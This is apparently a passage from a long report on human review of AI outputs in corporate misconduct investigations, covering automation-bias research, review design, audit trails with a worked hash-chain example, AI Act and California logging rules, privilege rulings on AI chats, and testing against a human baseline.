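The task closely resembles checking an AI-built timeline against invoices. But the participants were paid online workers rather than investigators, and they knew that every question had a definite answer. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, far more than a compliance reviewer would normally see, and this may have kept participants alert.

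### Biased recommendations

Some errors don't show in any single case. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) ran an online experiment at the University of Washington with 528 Americans. Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two from one other racial group. The fifth was clearly unsuitable.

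Without AI advice, participants chose mostly White candidates for well-paid jobs about half the time. This rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only White candidates for those jobs, and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. When the bias was milder, with the AI favouring White candidates in 74% of cases, participants favoured them in 75%. In some conditions, even participants who rated the recommendations as poor moved towards them. Hiring experience made no clear difference.

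Since the candidates were about equally good, no participant made an obviously wrong choice. The same can happen when an AI suggests which of several employees to investigate first. If it tends to pick those with foreign names, an investigator may still find good reasons to look at each one. She can't discover the bias by checking individual cases more carefully, so somebody has to compare the choices across many cases.

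The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals and found a different pattern. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of real applicants. The applicants had already completed a small task, and each participant's pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done on it. One group had no AI. Another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate.

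The professionals followed the two systems equally. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. The advice still affected whether they favoured women or men. They slightly favoured women without AI, no longer did so with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic AI.

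EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The data support that conclusion. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, because participants overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences, so automation bias isn't quite the right explanation. A manager who reviews an AI's recommended sanction can likewise add her own bias to the system's.

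### Professionals with expert tools

Doctors provide some of the best evidence on trained reviewers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, they moved to the AI's side of an important threshold, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. Those 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments, but the AI was right in many of the 560, so the experts must have given in to more than 7% of the wrong advice. The task is more like rating the severity of a report than weighing witness statements.

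Trials in which doctors use a language model to work through a patient's case come closer to an investigator's work. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three of them. In the first, doctors with access to GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 made better treatment decisions but took longer. In the third, from 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether doctors saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in either of the last two trials.

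A trained person working with a good model doesn't necessarily perform better than the model alone. The same pattern appeared when lawyers reviewed documents that software had selected. The trials with doctors measured overall performance and didn't count how many AI errors the doctors caught. They also used cases with an accepted answer, which an investigator choosing between two accounts of a conversation doesn't have.

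### Rare errors, fluent text and time pressure

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in pictures resembling luggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Specialists showed the same pattern in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in test mammograms slipped into their ordinary work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a laboratory session where half the images showed cancer.

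People who rarely find a problem come to expect none, stop looking sooner and need stronger signs before reporting one. Approving everything also feels safe if the AI is right 98% of the time, because the reviewer will be right just as often. The size of the effect may differ between reading case summaries and searching images, but the direction is probably the same. Reviewers are therefore likely to catch a smaller share of the errors as the AI improves.

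The errors that remain are also harder to see. Language models rarely misspell names, the kind of slip that Beck and colleagues' participants caught most often. A reviewer has to notice when a fluent sentence applies the wrong clause or drops a witness's qualification. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* points out that fluent explanations make advice more credible. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work in which people who had fluent AI help felt they understood a subject well but learned the least.

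Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, surveyed 63 people who had briefly used an AI tool for reviewing research papers. The tool stopped at fixed points and continued only after the user approved its work. Even so, 22 of the 63 said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. People may not act as they say they would in a survey, but some users clearly see no need for further checks even when a tool requires their approval.

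The pathology experts gave in to wrong advice about as often with a time limit as without one, but when they gave in under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. A company that counts only how many errors get through could therefore miss some of the harm that rushing causes.

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, whereas a compliance reviewer may use the same tool for years. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of such tools dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. Reviewers might learn where the tool is weak, or they might stop checking for mistakes. They could also lose the skill that review requires. Bengio and colleagues mention a clinical study in which doctors' ability to find tumours without AI was about 6% lower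 three months after AI support was introduced.

### What imperfect review achieves

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers catch and correct 60 of these, so 40 remain. They also wrongly change 2% of the 900 correct outputs, which adds 18 new errors. After review, 58 outputs are wrong instead of 100.

At two minutes per output, the review takes 33 hours, or about 48 minutes for each error it removes overall. At ten minutes per output, it takes 167 hours. If the extra time raises the number of errors caught from 60 to 80, 38 errors remain, and each of the 20 additional corrections takes nearly seven hours of extra review. That is a good use of time for findings that could end someone's career, but not for file notes.

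Review achieves much less when the AI is better. In the table, reviewers always spoil 2% of the correct outputs.

| Wrong outputs in 1,000 | Share that reviewers catch | Errors missed | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| 100 | 80% | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| 20 | 60% | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| 20 | 30% | 14 | 20 | 34 |

In the last two rows, more errors remain after review than the AI made. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors and spoil 2% of correct outputs reduce the number of errors only when more than about 3.2% of the AI's outputs are wrong. If they catch only 30% because errors are rare, that threshold rises to 6.25%.

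Accurate systems are still worth reviewing, because some errors do more harm than others. Preventing one false accusation may outweigh several badly reworded notes. But reviewers can make correct outputs worse, which is a reason to measure how often that happens as well as how often they miss errors, and to direct them to the outputs where a mistake would do serious harm.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

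Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee automated systems. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies create a false sense of security. They also make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, because officials can point to the person overseeing the system. When something goes wrong, that person may take the blame for a system they couldn't control.

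HMRC's child benefit exercise fits this argument well, because staff rather than software decided to suspend the payments. Some laws create the incentive that worries Green. Under California's privacy regulations, for instance, a business can avoid most of the duties on automated decisions by involving a qualified person.

Proving that a reviewer was ineffective can be difficult too. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) uses hiring as an example. If people disagree about what a fair decision would have been, it is hard to show that the AI led the reviewer to an unfair one. The paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now.

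Human reviewers can serve purposes other than catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price list several, such as giving reasons for a decision, protecting a person's dignity and slowing a process down. An employee facing dismissal has good reason to want a person to hear her, even if that person is no better than software at spotting false claims. But a manager needs time with the employee to hear her, and a review that consists of approving a score doesn't provide it.

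Green's critics can also point to Michigan, where fraud findings held up better when an investigator took part, although the cases may have differed. And the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk tools in addition to accuracy and risk management, so a provider can't offer a reviewer in place of a sound system.

These replies show that review can be worthwhile, but they don't show that any particular review works. Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to justify using the system and provide evidence that the planned oversight is effective. The public would have a say before the system goes live. A company has no electorate, but its audit committee could ask for the same evidence before it approves a tool that affects employees.

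### Which remedies reduce errors

**Judging before seeing the AI's answer** has the best experimental support. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide first. This doesn't fully protect them, since the pathology experts had made their own estimates and still gave up 38 correct ones. The method suits a severity rating, which takes a few minutes, but makes less sense for the summary of a sixty-page file, because the reviewer would have to read all sixty pages first.

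**Showing sources** helps when checking the answer is much easier than working it out from scratch. A link that opens the exact sentence in a witness statement makes checking that easy. An explanation written by the AI often doesn't, and explanations can even increase over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. Gaudeul and colleagues showed participants how much each characteristic, including gender, had contributed to an applicant's grade, but the discriminatory system still influenced them.

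Requiring **written reasons** only from reviewers who disagree with the AI can do more harm than good. Beck and colleagues' participants rejected fewer figures when a rejection meant extra typing, but they made no fewer errors overall. Such a requirement does harm where missing an error is much worse than spoiling a correct output. A better rule asks for the same effort either way, for example by having reviewers mark the passage that supports their answer. A box that accepts "reviewed and agreed" only slows people down. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people in simulated flights made fewer automation-bias errors if they expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance.

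**A second reviewer** adds less than one might expect. If two people each miss 40 of 100 errors for unrelated reasons, both miss only 16. But if 30 of the errors are too subtle for either of them, about 31 remain. Reviewers also change some correct outputs to wrong ones. If either can change an output alone, together they introduce about 36 errors, for a total of 67, compared with 58 for a single reviewer. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews in simulated flights did no better than people working alone. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers is weak evidence of accuracy when both have seen the same AI answer. The second person should work from the source without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's, and someone should settle their disagreements.

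**Limits on caseload** have less direct evidence behind them. Beck and colleagues found that participants who spent longer on the task were more accurate after adjusting for other differences, but slower people may have been more careful. The pathology results suggest that a limit would make errors smaller rather than rarer. A limit gives reviewers time to check the AI's work, but it reduces errors only if they use that time to open the source rather than reread the AI's summary.

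Reviewers need **authority to overrule the AI**, because an error they catch but can't correct stays in the file. But this authority doesn't improve their judgment. Participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study could overrule the AI freely and often did, but they earned no more than the group that had no AI. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override it. They also saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. Reviewers therefore also need written criteria, such as "change the category if it doesn't cover an allegation in the report", and managers who don't treat each disagreement with the AI as a delay.

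### Designing the review step

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) presents a framework for planning human oversight. In its worked example, an AI scores job applicants from recorded interviews, and the planner first describes the task, its risks and the system's inputs and outputs. This helps because a reviewer told only to "review the summary" has nothing specific to look for. For the warehouse clerk's report, the likely errors are a missing allegation, a severity rating that is too low and a claim stated as fact.

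The review could then run as follows:

1. The reviewer reads the original report with the AI's output hidden. She writes one line for each allegation and chooses a severity rating.
2. The software shows the AI's category, rating and summary next to the original, and highlights the passages that the summary did not use. The sentence about the colleague's lost shifts would stand out here.
3. Where her answer differs from the AI's, she goes back to the text and decides. She marks the supporting passage whether she keeps the AI's answer or changes it.
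4. If she wants to lower a severity rating or drop an allegation, a colleague who hasn't seen either answer reads the report as well. The stricter rating applies until they agree.
5. If she runs out of time, the report waits for another reviewer and the software alerts the head of the team. It never counts as approved because a deadline has passed.

For a report of a page or two, this should fit into the fifteen minutes allowed for a first reading in the earlier calculation. In a longer file, she can use the full procedure only for the main witnesses and the accused.

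Before relying on the procedure, the company should measure how many errors its reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly change. It can do this with seeded tests, which place cases with known answers in the normal queue. Every few months, someone outside the case team should also compare ratings and outcomes across sites, languages and groups of employees. A reviewer who sees one report at a time cannot notice if, for example, complaints in Polish keep getting lower ratings than similar ones in English.

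## What must the audit trail record?

The audit trail must prove that a named person with the authority and ability to change the decision saw the AI's output and the evidence behind it before the decision took effect. A company that reviews carefully but keeps no such record can still lose in court. Under California's SB 947, for instance, an employer may have to prove that it corroborated the AI's output before dismissing someone.

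### The fields, with one completed record

Byrne advises organisations to record when they used AI, what it produced, who reviewed the output, what changed and how they reached the final decision. That list leaves out what the AI received and which evidence the reviewer opened. Organisations need the first to work out why the AI made a mistake, and the second to tell whether the reviewer checked the output against evidence or only approved it.

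The table shows a fuller record for a version of the Polish warehouse report in which the clerk wrote only that deliveries didn't match the paperwork, that the site manager knew, and that a colleague who asked about it had lost his shifts.

| Field | Entry for report 412, 3 April 2028 |
|---|---|
| Input | Original Polish text and machine translation, received 08:57 |
| Model and version | Triage model 3.2, translation model 5.0 |
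| Instructions | Triage instructions, version 14; category list, version 6 |
| Sources retrieved | Two closed stock-keeping cases from the same site |
| Original output, 08:58 | Stock-keeping; minor; send to the site |
| Reviewer | Anna Nowak, triage lead, who may change the category, severity and route |
| Evidence opened | Polish original, 10:14 to 10:21 |
| First judgment, 10:21 | Fraud and possible retaliation; serious |
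| AI output displayed | 10:22 |
| Edits, 10:26 | Category, severity and route all changed |
| Reason | "The reporter accuses the site manager, and a colleague lost his shifts after asking. The site must not receive this." |
| Final decision, 10:27 | Serious; central investigators; no access for the site |
| Took effect | 10:28 |

The company needs to save both the model's output and its version number. A language model can answer the same prompt differently the next day, and vendors retire old versions, so running the model again won't reliably reproduce what Nowak saw. If the vendor later finds a fault in version 3.2, the company can use the saved version numbers to find every report that version handled.

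The retrieved sources help to explain the mistake. The two old stock-keeping cases may have led the model to choose the same label. If so, rewriting the instructions would not fix the problem. For a policy assistant, this field should contain the passages it used and the version of the policy they came from.

An AI agent's audit trail needs more entries because agents take several steps and may pass work to each other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes a chain of records from the source data to the action and its effects, with one entry for each handoff between agents. An investigator can then find the step where an error began.

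### Why "approved" proves little

A simpler system might have recorded only "Report 412: approved, A. Nowak, 10:27". That entry would look the same whether she had read the report in Polish or approved it without reading it. If someone later overwrote the AI's output, the entry would also not show what she had approved.

Opening times help show whether Nowak checked the summary against the original report. If she never opened the original, she can't have checked, unless she read it elsewhere. If she opened it after 10:28, she read it too late to influence the decision. Seven minutes with the report on screen makes a real check plausible, but the log would look the same if she had spent that time on the phone.

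Edits are better evidence of review because the reviewer had to work with the text. Changing "minor" to "serious" and giving a reason that mentions the lost shifts is hard to do without reading the report, whereas correcting a comma shows very little. If a company counts edits as a sign of diligence, reviewers will make many trivial ones. When an output is correct and needs no edits, the record should include the passage the reviewer marked to support her answer.

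The record also has to show that the reviewer could have changed the result. A job title is weak evidence of this. The record should include the permissions the reviewer's account had at the time of the review, because the company may have changed them since.

### Protecting the record against alteration

A reviewer accused of carelessness has a motive to alter the record afterwards. Append-only storage makes this harder by letting software add entries but not change or delete them. If Nowak notices a mistake in the reason she recorded, she adds a correction and the original stays visible.

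The company should also prevent case handlers from administering the log and log administrators from reading the reports. Otherwise one person could change a decision and remove the evidence of the change.

A hash chain can reveal changes that get past these controls. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter almost certainly gives a different one. In a chain, the software calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint together:

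Fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(fingerprint of entry *n* − 1, entry *n*)

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 64-character fingerprints, but a much weaker function is enough to show the principle. It represents each entry by a number, multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the entry's number, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder as the new fingerprint. For the first entry, the previous fingerprint is set to 1.

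| Entry | Number | Calculation before dividing by 997 | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI rates the report minor | 214 | 31 × 1 + 214 = 245 | 245 |
| 2. Nowak opens the original | 520 | 31 × 245 + 520 = 8,115 | 139 |
| 3. Nowak rates it serious | 662 | 31 × 139 + 662 = 4,971 | 983 |

Suppose an administrator later changes the first entry to "AI rates the report serious" to hide the tool's mistake, and the new text has the number 871. The entry's fingerprint should now be 902, but the log still contains 245, so anyone who repeats the calculation will notice the change.

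A careful administrator would recalculate the whole chain. He would get 902, 566 and 262, and the false log would be consistent. The change can be detected only if someone outside his control has kept the original final fingerprint, 983. The company could send the latest fingerprint to its external auditor every evening, which would expose later changes to the entries it covers. The administrator could still alter entries made since the last message, or delete the newest of them without breaking the chain.

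With only 997 possible fingerprints, someone could also easily invent a false entry that fits. An entry with the number 1,211 has the same fingerprint as the original 214. SHA-256 has so many possible results that nobody has found a practical way to create a false entry that matches.

Even with a strong function and an outside copy, the chain proves only that the entries have not changed since the auditor received the fingerprint. The entries may have been false when the software wrote them, and an event it never logged leaves no gap in the chain. If Nowak shared her password, the log shows her name even for work someone else did.

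### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, and for employment tools they start on 2 December 2027. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it performs. The article sets minimum log contents only for certain remote biometric identification systems. Those contents include the period of each use and the people who verified the results. A fraud-scoring tool could therefore comply with Article 12 without logging who reviewed each score.

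Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can set a different period.

Six months can be too short a time to keep logs for a misconduct case. Suppose a tool rates a report on 10 January, the company dismisses a manager on 20 June, and he challenges the dismissal in September. The company would have deleted the log of the rating in July. Keeping logs longer doesn't help if they are on the vendor's servers and the company can't retrieve them, so the contract should let the company export them in a readable form.

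### California's law on AI-written police reports

California has a more specific law on the use of AI in police reports. Governor Newsom signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 13663 of the California Penal Code. It covers software that drafts police reports from camera footage or audio, or that uses generative AI to turn an officer's dictated report into a narrative. It may not cover an officer's use of a general chatbot to write a report from typed notes.

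Each finished report must name every AI program used and state that AI wrote it fully or in part. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The police agency must keep the first draft produced solely by AI, along with an audit trail, for as long as it keeps the report. The audit trail must identify any video or audio used to create the report and the person who used the AI.

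Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* describes California as the first state to require police to disclose their use of generative AI in writing reports. That is doubtful because the digital-rights group EFF had already named Utah among the states passing laws on these tools.

The rule on first drafts responds to a dispute over Draft One, a product from the body-camera company Axon that uses an officer's body-camera audio to write a report for the officer to edit. Axon had designed it not to keep the original draft, partly to spare police and prosecutors more material to disclose. EFF objected that this made it hard to find out which parts of a report the AI had written. An officer questioned about a false sentence could blame the software, and nobody could check whether the software had written it.

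Axon has a reasonable argument against keeping drafts. Police forces have never kept every unfinished version that officers typed themselves, and a defence lawyer could confront an officer with a sentence that the AI wrote and the officer rejected. The law deals with this by providing that a draft is not the officer's statement, so the draft can be used to trace an error without becoming a second version of the officer's account.

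Public defenders sponsored the bill. In a California Senate press release, Kate Chatfield of their association argued that police narratives too often become the "default truth" even when they contain errors. The same can happen with a company's investigation report, which managers may read without looking at the evidence.

The final law requires agencies to keep only the first draft, though an earlier text (California Legislature, 2025) would have required them to keep all drafts. Amendments also narrowed the audit trail, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis. Comparing the first draft with the signed report shows the overall changes, but not who made each one or when. The law doesn't require anyone to keep a second draft written by the AI, or to record which version of the model was used or whether the officer watched the footage before signing.

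The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's guidance, *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, repeats most of these duties and reminds staff that they are responsible for the contents of their reports. A company could adopt the same duties for investigation findings, but should also record the model's version, the evidence the investigator opened and the time of each edit. Keeping drafts of routine acknowledgements would be excessive.

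### Keeping evidence without exposing the reporter

A complete audit trail can endanger the person who made the report. Their words may appear in the original, the translation, the prompt, the summary, the vendor's logs and several backups. An IT technician who can't open the case file may still be able to read a log. The Whistleblowing Directive's protection of the reporter's identity applies to these copies too.

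The log should therefore contain case numbers, times, versions and fingerprints, while the text stays in the restricted case file. A plain fingerprint can still reveal a name, because someone with the staff list could calculate the fingerprint of every employee's name and look for a match. Adding a long random value to the text before calculating the fingerprint prevents this, as long as the value stays in the case file.

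This arrangement also lets the company delete a report without breaking the hash chain. When a report is due for deletion, the company deletes the text and the random value from the case file and any backups. The fingerprint remains in the log, but nobody can connect it to the clerk's words. A new entry records the deletion.

The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. The Whistleblowing Directive applies a similar limit to stored reports, and some national laws set a specific period. In Poland, it is three years from the end of the calendar year in which the follow-up ended. In Germany, it is normally three years after the procedure closes, but an organisation can keep the file longer if necessary and proportionate. The AI Act's six-month period for keeping logs is a minimum, so a company can usually comply with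 both sets of rules by keeping each case's logs for as long as its case file.

Rejected AI output is harder to deal with. Suppose a summary invents a previous fraud conviction for the site manager and Nowak deletes the sentence. Keeping the original output means storing a false and damaging claim about the manager, but destroying it removes the proof that the AI made the claim up and that Nowak caught it. The best compromise is to keep the original in a restricted part of the case file, marked as rejected, and to exclude it from searches and from the AI's future input.

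Under US law, a company must suspend these deletion periods for relevant records once litigation is reasonably likely. The law firm Katten recommends that the notices companies then send to staff expressly mention AI tools. Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026) also describes a May 2025 order that made OpenAI keep output logs even where users or privacy laws required their deletion. A European company with a lawsuit in America can face the same conflict. It should preserve the records of the disputed case and let ordinary deletion continue elsewhere, since courts are generally concerned only with relevant material.

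### Can an opponent demand the AI conversations?

In American litigation, each side can usually demand the other's relevant documents, and Katten notes that courts generally treat prompts and chat histories like other electronic records. Attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice, may protect these records. So may the work-product doctrine, which covers material prepared for litigation.

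The first major ruling on privilege for AI conversations came in *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud case against Bradley Heppner, a company executive. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, Heppner used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. FBI agents later seized about 31 documents recording these conversations. Rakoff (2026) ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection applied to them.

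Judge Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to use conversations for training and disclose them to third parties. Heppner had also used Claude on his own initiative, and sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged. Rakoff wrote that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent.

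Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and warn that a defendant who used an AI translator could also lose privilege. That would matter to a multinational company whose employees and lawyers don't share a language. The possible exception for tools that lawyers direct might cover some of these cases, but Rakoff did not decide this.

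Other courts have been more willing to protect AI conversations as work product. A tracker by the law firm Crowell (2026) lists these decisions:

| Case | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Michigan | 10 February 2026 | Protected the ChatGPT materials of a plaintiff without a lawyer. Using ChatGPT did not waive protection because it is "a tool, not a person". |
| *Morgan v. V2X*, Colorado | 30 March 2026 | Work-product protection can cover such a litigant's AI conversations, but he had to name the tool he used. |
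| *Fontainebleau v. Boteach*, Florida | 21 October 2026 | Protection is possible even without a lawyer's direction, but the party must justify it document by document. |

In June, the Texas Business Court also mostly upheld protection for a party's ChatGPT conversations but imposed some duties to disclose, according to *What Happens In AI Tools Doesn't Stay In AI Tools* (2026) by Duane Morris, a firm that represented one of the parties.

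These decisions conflict with Heppner less than they seem to, because Heppner was a criminal case and federal civil procedure protects material a party prepares for litigation, with or without a lawyer. But Rakoff also rejected an earlier civil decision that took the broader view, so another judge who follows him might rule against a company in a civil case.

A business account with strict confidentiality terms only partly solves the privilege problem. Katten thinks Heppner probably wouldn't apply to confidential internal systems, while Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that its reasoning extends to some business tools that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. The second view is safer for compliance teams. A good contract resolves Rakoff's objection about confidentiality, but an investigator who consults the tool on her own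 still isn't communicating with a lawyer. Gunderson Dettmer's *AI Tools And Confidentiality* (2026) warns that confidentiality terms alone do not create privilege.

Most triage logs probably won't be protected from disclosure, because companies sort hotline reports as part of ordinary business, not for a particular lawsuit. Where prompts are protected, a party can lose that protection by relying on the results in court filings, as happened in two copyright cases that Katten describes. If an employer defends a dismissal by pointing to its AI-assisted investigation, the other side will probably argue that the employer has lost protection for its prompts too.

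Staff should write prompts and reasons on the assumption that an opponent may read them. Marchand and Lawrence (2026) report in *AI Legal Watch* that, in a Delaware dispute over the purchase of a video game studio, the court found the chatbot conversations of the buyer's chief executive especially persuasive. A prompt such as "find a reason to dismiss her" would be just as useful to an employee's lawyer. If the company needs legal advice on a case, its lawyers should direct that use of AI and keep it separate from the ordinary audit trail.

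### Prompts that select the evidence

Two later rulings concern expert witnesses, who must disclose more about their work than an internal investigator does. In September 2026, a federal court in Nevada ruled on an expert who had used ChatGPT to research and draft his report. National Law Review's *An Expert's AI History Is Not an Open Book* reports that he had to hand over the AI's summaries of past cases because he had considered them in forming his opinions. The court protected his questions and drafts and overturned an order to produce the entire 40-page log.

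A Connecticut court reached a different result on prompts in the Conservation Law Foundation's pollution case against Shell. The foundation's expert, the historian Naomi Oreskes, testified that she had used AI "as a sieve" to find potentially relevant documents. Her assistant ran the searches with GPT-4o. The foundation argued that the team had used only "search terms", but the assistant's declaration mentioned prompts. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are Subject to Compelled Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge ordered disclosure of the prompts in May because selecting documents was part of Oreskes's method.

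In November, a district judge upheld the order and added that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions. He gave the foundation until 18 December to comply. But according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), the team had not kept a complete record, and the foundation had told Shell that nobody stored the experimental prompts.

The Nevada expert's questions mainly revealed what he thought important, whereas the Connecticut prompts determined which documents the expert saw. Neither ruling binds other courts or directly covers internal investigations. But an accused manager could fairly ask how the company chose 200 emails out of 45,000, and whether its search would have found the ones that helped him. The investigator can answer only if the software saved every prompt as she ran it, including the early attempts she abandoned.

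## How can the AI and its reviewers be tested together?

A company can give the AI and its reviewers cases whose answers it knows, and check random samples of their everyday work. It has to test the AI alone, the reviewers alone and the two together, because reviewers who work well by themselves may do worse once they see the AI's answer.

### What US prosecutors ask

When American prosecutors decide whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek, they consider whether its compliance programme worked. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* lists questions they may ask. The September 2024 edition added several about AI, including AI that the compliance team uses. Prosecutors may ask what "baseline of human decision-making" the company uses to assess its AI, whether it monitors and tests the AI, and how quickly it can detect and correct bad decisions.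 They may also ask how it measures the "accuracy, precision, or recall" of its data models.

The document prescribes no pass mark or testing method, and neither does the memo that Attorney General Todd Blanche issued to supplement it on 3 December 2026. In its announcement of the memo, the Department of Justice (2026) calls AI "Super Intelligence", a term that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to use. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, points out that the definition is broad enough to cover many ordinary business tools. It would probably cover a hotline classifier.

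Under the memo, prosecutors examine what the company allowed the AI to do, who was responsible for oversight, and whether the controls were a reasonable response to the risks. Telling an AI to "follow the law" does not by itself show that the controls work, according to a passage quoted in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). Prosecutors also ask whether it was reasonable to choose "zero data retention", where the model's provider doesn't store prompts or outputs. A company that chooses it must save the outputs itself to be able to test them later.

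Some companies may worry that a failed test will become evidence against them, but Robinson reports that weak controls do not necessarily establish the state of mind that most offences require, though there are exceptions, such as the Bank Secrecy Act. Prosecutors may also give credit for a programme that focused on the right risks, even if it failed to prevent the misconduct. If a company finds a fault and repairs it, it can show prosecutors the test. It will be in a worse position if it ignores the fault, but the fault would have harmed people even if no one had tested for it.

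### Building the human baseline

Suppose the company with the Polish warehouse takes last year's 1,000 hotline reports. Two experienced investigators separately mark every report as serious or not serious, using the same written criteria. They see the original text, but not the AI's output, the old label, the outcome or each other's answers. If each investigator spends 15 minutes on a report, the review takes 500 hours and costs €30,000 at €60 an hour.

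| | Second reader: serious | Second reader: not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: serious | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| First reader: not serious | 15 | 935 | 950 |
| Total | 55 | 945 | 1,000 |

The readers agree on 975 reports, or 97.5%. That sounds better than it is, because two people who each call about 95% of reports harmless will agree on most of them by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

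κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the readers would agree if each kept their own share of "serious" labels but assigned them at random. Here it is (0.05 × 0.055) + (0.95 × 0.945), or 0.9005. Kappa is (0.975 − 0.9005) ÷ (1 − 0.9005), or about 0.75.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. On a common scale, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial", but these limits are only conventions. Kappa depends on how common the category is. If both readers had marked a quarter of the reports serious, the same 97.5% agreement would give a kappa of 0.93. The company should therefore compare kappas only between similar sets of reports.

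If kappa is low, the criteria are usually too vague. One reader may treat any mention of lost shifts as possible retaliation, while the other requires a stated link to a complaint. The company should clarify the criteria before it tests the AI, because no system can reliably meet a standard that the company's own experts don't agree on.

The readers then discuss the 25 reports they disagreed on, and a third person decides any that they can't settle. Suppose 10 of the 25 turn out to be serious, 4 that only the first reader had marked and 6 that only the second had. Adding the 40 that both readers had marked gives the company 50 known serious reports.

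The first reader had marked 44 of these 50 (88%) and the second 46 (92%). Those figures overstate how well the readers detect serious reports, because they helped to set the correct answers, and a serious report that both overlooked counts as harmless. They also had plenty of time. A fairer baseline is what the ordinary triage staff decided when the reports arrived. Suppose the staff had marked 40 of the 50 (80%) as serious.

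### Testing before use

The company now runs the AI on the same 1,000 reports. It finds 45 of the 50 serious ones, so its measured sensitivity is 90%. Another 50 serious reports might have given a different result, and a confidence interval shows how much uncertainty such a small number leaves. The Wilson method works well for percentages near 0 or 100:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

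Here *p* is 0.9, *n* is 50, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 79% to 96%. In a year with 50 serious reports, the AI could therefore be expected to miss between 2 and 11 of them. If the company had tested 200 serious reports and the AI had found 180, the interval would have narrowed to between 85% and 93%.

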